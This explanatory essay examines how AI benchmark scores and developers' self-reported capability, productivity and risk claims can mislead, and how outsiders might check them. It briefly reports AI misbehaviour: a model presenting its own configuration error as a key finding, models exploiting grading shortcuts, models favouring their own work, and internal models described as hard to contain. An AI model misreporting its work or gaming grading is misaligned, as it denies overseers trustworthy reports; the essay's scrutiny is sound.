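### Full marks, and compared with whom?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI says that Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and its 100% on ExploitBench are at the limit of what those tests can measure. The ExploitBench score shows that Astra can exploit the flaws that ExploitBench tests, but not how much harder a flaw it could exploit. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, argue that saturation is less alarming than it looks. One remedy is to keep making harder tests, and they have helped to develop one with much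 longer programming tasks. But scores on a new test can't be compared with scores on the old one without some extra work.

Whether AI has reached human level on a saturated benchmark, as developers often say, depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. For the first version of ARC-AGI, the official evidence that people could solve the private tasks came from two testers, who scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second version, acknowledges that there was no official human baseline under consistent conditions. Other researchers had tested online workers on the public tasks, but the results varied with who took part, how motivated they were and how much time they had. The paper also notes that highly intelligent people could solve over 97% of the first version without much effort. A model could therefore get full marks on it and still be far less capable than those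 people.

Larger samples don't always help. ReliabilityBench, another test of language models, has results from 189 people in the United States and Britain, aged 19 to 78. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) could not use these results to compare models with particular groups, such as people with a science degree, because the data contain nothing about individual participants.

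Whether a model does better or much worse than humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. Astra wins 17% of runs at Slay the Spire's hardest setting, far below the estimated 85% for the top human players, but it may well do better than the average person who owns the game.

### Right once or right every time

Average accuracy also hides how often a model fails at something it can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google benchmark designed to measure this. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped in fours, with an original and three close variants in each group.

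The exam uses two opposite ways of scoring repeated attempts. Pass@4 counts a success if at least one of four attempts is right, while pass^4 requires all four to be right. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly each time, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ and pass^4 = *p*⁴

If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@4) is 99.99%, while its chance of succeeding all four times (pass^4) is 66%. The same model can therefore look almost perfect or unreliable, depending on the measure. Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure, family pass^4, requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants of a question.

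Of the 18 models tested, the best five got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, and in every family they succeeded at least once. When they had to succeed consistently, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Questions that depend on vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with those than with text questions.

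The best models failed 14% of the easy tasks in Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, but they would fail a smaller share of an ordinary sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it raises the failure rate. Someone who uses a model only for text should also expect fewer failures than the overall figure suggests.

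The selection could also affect the ranking. Two of the five earlier models were from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If newer models inherit their predecessors' weaknesses, the questions may be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first. But Google can't have designed the exam to favor its own models, since none of them topped the list, as Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

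People are inconsistent too. In an experiment with 70 people, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) retested participants on everyday reasoning questions they had got wrong, and found only moderate consistency between their two answers. So a model doesn't have to be right every time to match a person. But an employer who wants a model to run a process unsupervised needs to know what share of tasks it gets right every time, and most benchmarks report only the average score.

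### Graded like an employee

The most direct way to find out whether a model can do a job is to give it the job, but this is rare. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence that tests of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them.

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a model's score as the share of the requirements for human staff that the model's work met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

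A model that meets 65% of a task's requirements may not deliver 65% of the value, because the requirements it misses can be the ones that matter most. Hong and colleagues say that a 65% score is still a failed task, because they would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had handed it in. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

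Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

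Two models with the same index score can differ a lot in how useful they are to a particular employer. The size of the difference is less certain. With 11 tasks, as in October, each task would be worth about 9 points, so two very bad results could produce the whole gap. Epoch AI is also only one employer, with its own taste in charts and research.

A different model came first on GDPx, another work-based test, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The test has 206 tasks in fields including chip design, law, finance and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Both results could be right, because the two tests cover different jobs. A claim that one of these models is "best at real work" can't be checked until someone specifies which jobs it covers.

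### What flawed benchmarks are still good for

Defenders of benchmarks reply, with good reason, that a test can be a poor measure of a job and still show which models are better and how fast they are improving. Despite their criticism, Salaudeen and colleagues note that when a new training method raises scores on several benchmarks, it also tends to raise performance on new, real tasks.

Faulty tasks distort scores more than rankings. If 16% of tasks are nearly impossible, every model without access to the answers loses about the same number of points, and the order stays the same. Contamination distorts rankings more, because one model may have been trained on more of the answers than another.

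The Remote Labor Index is one way to check the reply. Human judges compare an AI's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and web apps, with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. According to Import AI (2026), the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, so the progress that benchmarks showed over that period was real. Fable 5 scored the 16.1%, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5. It also beat a version of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, by 80.3% to 58.6%. Fable 5 ranked higher on both tests, but it would have been a serious mistake to read its 80.3% as the share of paid work it could do.

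Rankings are less dependable when models' scores are close. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. A developer could truthfully claim first place for either model by choosing which score to cite. Benchmarks can support the claim that this year's models are better than last year's, or that one model is well ahead of another at a specific kind of task. A company choosing between two leading models would probably learn more by trying both on a few dozen of its own tasks.

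## Why outsiders cannot easily rerun a developer's test

To rerun a developer's test, an outsider needs the same model version, tasks, test setup and grading, plus the money and permission to use them. The developer of a closed model controls the version and often most of the rest. An outsider who lacks one of these can still run a similar test, but if the scores differ, it is hard to tell whether the developer's score was wrong.

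### What goes missing

A model's name doesn't identify its version. Developers usually offer a general name that points to the current version, and they can update that version without telling anyone. Some also offer fixed versions but eventually retire them, and then outsiders can't repeat tests that used them. Sometimes the version in the announcement never goes on sale.

The tester also needs to know the reasoning budget, meaning how much computing the model may use on a task before it answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement within hours of publishing it. For example, the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal version of ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later said that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it might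 change the number back. A customer who tried to reproduce the 11.5% would have failed without knowing why.

A model's score can depend heavily on its budget of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). In hacking exercises run by the AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's guide for outside testers, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so nobody knows where it would have stopped. GPT-5.5 also did better in OpenAI's own hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that even small details, such as spacing or the handling of the marker that opens a text, can shift some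 models' scores a lot.

Developers don't keep their own setups fixed either. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic changed its setup for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 489 of the 500 tasks and had three tools. Claude 4 attempted all 500 with two tools and its reasoning turned off. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic turned reasoning on and averaged the results of 25 runs, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five runs at maximum reasoning effort. Some of the apparent progress between Claude models could therefore come from changes in the setup.

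Outsiders can't rerun a test on a private benchmark, and even on a public one they may not use the same tasks as the developer. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of one benchmark's 500 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23.

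The way a test is graded can change the result as much as the choice of model. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After its staff reviewed the successes and threw out those in which the model had exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A rerun with automatic grading alone would have reproduced the mistaken 13-hour estimate. The tasks themselves can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

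Long tasks are expensive to rerun. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt that used 100 million tokens would cost $1,000. Running 20 such tasks 25 times each would cost $500,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford but many academic groups could not.

Some outsiders also need permission to run a test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that companies' terms of service discourage honest safety research because researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. It proposed that developers promise not to punish good-faith testing. A test's owner, who is sometimes a developer, can also refuse to share it.

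### What open weights allow

Open-weight models remove several of these obstacles. A tester can keep the same version and run it years later without asking anyone. The developer can't change that copy or see the test questions. The tester still needs the developer's tasks and test setup, as well as enough hardware. Two companies that host the same weights may also configure them differently.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Someone who wants to know what AI of roughly today's level can do in that field may therefore have to wait only about half a year for a model anyone can examine. But tests of an open-weight model can't confirm a score that OpenAI reported for Astra.

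### How far apart two correct scores can be

A faithful rerun will rarely give exactly the same score, because a model's output is partly random. The number of tasks in the test affects how large a difference should worry a checker.

Suppose a model solves 70% of 500 tasks. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. If two models are tested independently, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or about 2.9 points. The scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or nearly 6 points, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A score of 74% against a rival's 70% is therefore only weak evidence that a developer's model is better.

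When two models attempt the same 500 tasks, a tester can detect a smaller lead by comparing their results task by task than by comparing only their total scores. If the models get different results on only a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.2 / 500), or 2 percentage points, so a lead of about 4 points is enough to distinguish them statistically. But this calculation requires both models' results on every task, and announcements often give only the total.

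The number of attempts can matter far more than chance. A model that solves a task 30% of the time per try will solve it at least once in five independent tries with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

For the same model on the same task, one tester could correctly report 30% by counting only the first try, and another 83% by counting a success in any of five tries. The difference may matter a lot in practice. Five tries are fine for a hacker who can see at once whether an attack worked, but not for a hospital that has to act on the first answer.

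Scores on whole benchmarks usually rise less than this, because the model fails some tasks however many times it tries. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pooled 127 runs of various models from 2025 on a set of 290 hard maths problems. Together, the runs solved 165 of them, or 57%. If each problem had had even a 10% chance of being solved in each run, the models would have solved practically all of them.

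### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics, in which a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its then-unreleased model o3 could solve 25% of the problems. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI published its own test of the released model on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10%, according to Dataconomy.

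Chance can't explain this. The combined standard error of the two scores is under 4 points, and the gap is 15. But the tests differed, or may have differed, in nearly everything that a rerun should hold fixed:

| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An early version of o3 | The o3 that went on sale |
| Problems | Possibly an older set of 180 | A newer set of 290 |
| Harness | OpenAI's own, possibly more powerful | Epoch AI's own |
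| Computing | "Aggressive" settings, in OpenAI's words | Probably much less |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists differences in the problems, harness and computing as possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's 25% score for o3 and Epoch AI's lower one, and says that Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs. The change of model is more certain. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview that outsiders had tested in December. Alongside the 25%, OpenAI had also published a lower score for o3 that matched Epoch AI's result. Most likely, both scores were correct, but customers who expected the model that scored 25% never got it.

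Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's 300 core problems and owns them. Epoch AI can't give the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written consent. OpenAI could see the problems and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was holding back. Epoch AI also needed permission from OpenAI to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

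Seeing the solutions does not mean that a developer trained its model on them. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch AI, which had made the test, "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-back problems.

The next model, o3-mini, had a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the public also can't see the questions, so if a model's score doubled, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had become much better at mathematics or the set just contained many problems that were easier than they looked.

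The o3 dispute concerned a version of FrontierMath that Epoch AI has since replaced. Epoch AI released the second version on 12 June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Models have now solved most of the benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Epoch AI's scores for Fable 5 as 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest part. OpenAI reports 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra.

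Tier 4 has only 43 problems, two of them public, so a score of 97.6% means solving 40 of the 41 private ones. Forlini found that OpenAI's September announcement first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on Tier 4, then at 78%, and then at 83%. Those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41, so the initial drop of about ten points was a difference of only four problems.

### Private variants before Llama 4

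An outsider may also not know how many models a developer tested before choosing which score to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

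Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Academic laboratories tested none. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer, so they had a reason to complain, and they could run an experiment because Cohere had its own models on the site.

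"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to Chatbot Arena, got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A developer who could withdraw the lower score would have gained several places each time.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their ratings didn't really differ. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because picking the best of many noisy scores partly rewards luck. With a margin of error of about 20 points either way, the standard error is about 10, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would be rated about 20 points too high on average.

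LMArena had a better reply on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena pointed out that such results depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning about 52% of contests, so luck alone probably didn't turn a weak model into a leader.

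But variants also differ for reasons other than luck. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is good, and said that its policy, public since March 2024, let any developer test as many variants as it had room for. That defence works if the developer then releases the winner. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first public response did not address the cherry-picking, which he thought was the most interesting part of the complaint. The community could have learned from the unpublished scores how good a developer's models usually were.

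Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by using an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. Anyone could download Llama 4, but outsiders can't use the public version to rerun a test of a different model.

LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Their remedy is better, because readers who know that a score is the best of 27 variants can correct for that.

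### Which chatbot did they test?

Companies can use the same uncertainty about versions to dismiss an unfavourable result. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before publishing its articles on those claims, and in five months it found 39 major errors. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one of Google's Gemini models accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real.

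Full Fact had used the developer interface, through which software sends requests to a model. OpenAI replied that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had sent links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that Full Fact had tested out-of-date models through a channel that most people don't use. It said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, its chatbot "consistently debunked" them.

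The objections are partly valid. Two of Full Fact's three Gemini models belonged to an older generation, and a chatbot that can't open a link may just guess. But Google's retest didn't repeat the original test either, because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company and published its articles. Full Fact had already seen chatbots correct themselves by citing those articles, so the website may have done well because the answers were now online. Full Fact couldn't easily have met Google's standard, since it can't tell which version people get in the apps. It hadn't specified an exact version of ChatGPT or Grok even in the developer interface. It also reported 39 errors but no error rate, so its results don't show how often the chatbots are wrong.

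An app can also answer differently from the developer interface even when both use the same model. For example, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) lists directing people to accurate voting information among the company's election safeguards. A company can add such a feature to its app without changing the model, and a tester who uses only the developer interface would miss it.

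Testers have known about this problem since at least 2024. That January, about 50 experts tested five models on election questions through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. They acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers* that the web versions don't always answer the same way. Developer interfaces are still useful for testing because a tester can send thousands of identical questions and record the settings. Testing them also matters because other companies build products on them. The sensible course is to run most of the test through the developer interface and repeat a sample in the app.

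Even the same chatbot app may give different users different answers. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers found this in chatbots' answers about elections, though they thought it too early to say anything definite about bias or accuracy. If the variation is large, testing from a single account isn't enough, and two honest testers could get different results without either making a mistake.

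### Better reports

Much of the confusion over o3 would have disappeared if OpenAI had published the model version, the list of problems and the computing budget with the score. Several groups now want reports to include such details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard called STREAM for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM lists what a developer should disclose about how it built the test, got the best performance from the model and interpreted the result. A reader can then judge whether the test was rigorous, even if the questions are too dangerous to publish.

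OpenAI's guide for outside testers covers capabilities more broadly. Under it, a report should state the claim the test supports, the system and harness used, how many attempts and tokens the model had, and how the tester looked for problems such as leaked answers. The guide also separates two claims that people often confuse. A tester should use the strongest credible harness to show the best a model can do, but hold the conditions fixed to compare models. On this view, Astra's 99.9% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 are both legitimate, but only the lower score belongs in a ranking of models that all used the standard harness.

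OpenAI's own reports don't always meet the standard the guide sets for outsiders. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card gives "barely any details" about an internal test of how often the model makes things up. The card omits even the number of questions in the test. Astra's score went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, and without that number outsiders can't calculate whether the change was bigger than chance.

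Epoch AI shows that full disclosure is possible. It publishes its FrontierMath prompt and code, explains that a model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens and is cut off at a million, and lets readers inspect complete records of runs on the public problems. The law doesn't yet require this much. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to test their models with "standardised protocols", but El Filali and Bedar note that it gives little guidance on what those are.

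### Proof that a model got a score

A detailed report can still be false, but cryptography could in principle let a developer prove a score without handing over the model. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short string that would change if the weights did but doesn't reveal them. It then runs the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint gave these answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) describes such a system. Its main drawback is that producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, which is a serious obstacle when the model is already expensive to run.

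Secure hardware is a cheaper option. Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change, and the chip can sign a statement of which program ran inside. A developer could load its weights there and an outsider could load private questions, without either seeing the other's secrets. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that ran benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. Users have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has found a way to break into the sealed area.

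Running tests in a sealed machine would help most when the tests are private. If Epoch AI had been able to run its held-back problems on o3 this way in December 2024, it could have vouched for the score on the day of the announcement while OpenAI kept its unreleased weights secret.

But a proof covers only the run it describes. It doesn't show that the tasks measure the ability in the benchmark's title, that the grading is fair, or that the model didn't see the answers in training. A developer could also prove the scores of 27 variants and publish only the best, unless the rules required it to register every run in advance. Customers in April 2025 couldn't have learned from a proof of o3's 25% that they were getting a different model. To let them check, OpenAI would have had to attach a signed fingerprint to the answers it sold, which customers could compare with the one in the announcement.

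## Claims that rest on the developer's own data

Cryptography can only help with claims about a test that somebody could define and run. Many of the most important claims of 2026 are instead about a developer's internal operations and models, such as how much of the research its AI agents do, how much faster its staff work, or what its unreleased models are like. The developer collects and analyses the data, and outsiders see only its write-up of the results.

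### Correct numbers, misleading picture

A developer that reports its own test results decides which tests to run, which results to publish, what to compare them with and how to label them. It can mislead readers at any of these steps without publishing a false number.

Suppose a developer compares its new model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks. Luck alone will put the new model ahead on about half of them. If the developer publishes only those results, readers will see the new model win every comparison, even though every score is correct. Statistical tests don't fix this, because on any one benchmark the new model still has a 2.5% chance of a lead that passes the usual 95% test. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one such lead in 20 comparisons is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

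Success stories chosen by a developer can show that a model is sometimes useful, but not how often. When OpenAI described how GPT-5 had helped scientists, it acknowledged that its case studies were "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample". A handful of such stories would look the same whether the model had helped with half of all projects or one in a thousand.

The size of a reported gain also depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. According to The State of AI, a site that covers the industry, the headline figure for code in the same Anthropic report was about twice as high. Both figures can be right, because more code isn't the same as more useful work. But the staff had to imagine how much they would have done without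 AI, and a fourfold gain over that imagined baseline is weak evidence of how much faster the models are improving.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set the goal, wrote the definition and judged that it had succeeded. The same report disclosed that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Many people would still call that an intern, but some would expect an intern who "can" do a task to do it most of the time.

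### What OpenAI's 46% means

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without human intervention 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported.

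Everything behind these numbers came from OpenAI. Its researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and the company estimated how long each would have taken a person and decided what counted as success. In the September report, an AI agent judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 40 and leave 20 in doubt, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' rates can't be read as one trend.

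The rise from 23% to 46% also doesn't prove that the agents got better. Suppose they succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of awkward ones, and never improve. If routine tasks make up 26% of the work in March, the overall rate is

0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%

If researchers learn what agents are good at, and routine tasks make up 72% of the work by October, the rate is

0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 10% = 46%

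OpenAI gave this warning itself, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because models also did much better on outside tests such as the Remote Labor Index during 2026. The mix could also hide some of the improvement. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks than before. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, that would have lowered the success rate.

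Checking the 46% figure would require records of what researchers asked for, what the agents did and whether anyone used the result. Those records are full of OpenAI's research plans, so an error in the figure could go unnoticed outside the company for years. By contrast, when OpenAI published a batch of mathematical results in October, readers had manuscripts to examine. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI.

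Outsiders can at best study public traces of the same work. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long each accepted change by 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' days contained an estimated 24 hours or more of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Anyone can repeat this analysis, but Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would build less or build different things.

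Anthropic's own index, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is different again. It had Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it measures | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 46% | Tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished unaided, out of those handed to them | OpenAI |
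| Anthropic, 26% | Research and development work, weighted by human working time, in which Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision | Anthropic, partly using Claude |
| Anthropic, about 4x | Staff output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | The staff themselves |
| Epoch AI, 8% | Days on which a Codex contributor's changes would have taken over 24 hours without AI | Language models, using public code |

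The first row is a success rate and the second is a share of all the work, so they don't show that OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic.

OpenAI also estimated that agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, and at 25% of those involving writing code to run and serve models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the second figure as a 75% failure rate, but some of that 75% may be tasks that agents finished with human help.

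OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 25% as well as the 79%, along with its staff's complaints about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgment. Critics have used its data to dispute the boldest forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI with estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark, which were 33 times as long. Naam concludes that real work is much messier than benchmarks and that the forecasts are badly off. He may be right about the direction of the error. But researchers don't choose their requests to make a fair test, and some of what they ask for may be impossible, so the size of the gap is as hard to check as the 46%.

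### Asking the staff

Developers also use staff surveys as evidence of how dangerous their models are. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the argument in May, with access to some unpublished Anthropic material, and found that the survey provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk".

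METR objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the survey. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a no, and one answer can matter in a small survey. For example, if all 20 people in a random sample answer no, up to about 14% of the whole staff could still think yes (0.86²⁰ is about 5%). If one of the 20 never answered and would have said yes, the limit rises to about 22%. METR also thought the argument had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research, and add to the risk, well before it could do all of the research itself.

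METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The lack of reports is fairly strong evidence for a model on sale, because many customers would have liked to automate their research and some would have talked about it. It wouldn't be useful evidence for a model that only Anthropic could use. By the time of METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the claim nor the review covered.

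A bigger sample would not be enough, because people can be wrong about their own productivity. METR showed this in a 2025 randomised trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

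The slowdown finding is now out of date. It came from early-2025 tools, used on unusually large projects by developers who knew the code unusually well. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes two of the projects, which had about 100,000 and 8 million lines of code. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the results suggested a speed-up, but it reported in February 2026 that it no longer trusted the design. Many developers were withholding tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which it helped most. So the best method for checking a productivity claim has become harder to use as the tools have improved.

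The 39-point gap between what the developers believed and their measured times is still relevant. It doesn't show that Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains today, since the error could have shrunk or changed direction. But the median of "four times" from 130 people reflects what they believe, and nobody has published a comparison with measured times.

### Models that outsiders can't use

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that these models were far stronger than anything on sale and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the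 companies to stop training new models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back, and that it had already delayed one model's training to allow more security work. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company confirmed or denied what the employees had said about the models.

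Outsiders can't test the employees' account or the companies' assurances, because they can't use the models or see the containment tests, and they don't know what result would count as "too unsafe to release". Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but they may all have heard about the same few tests, and worried employees are more likely to call a reporter than contented ones. Outsiders also don't know what share of the staff "many employees" represents. The report is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are.

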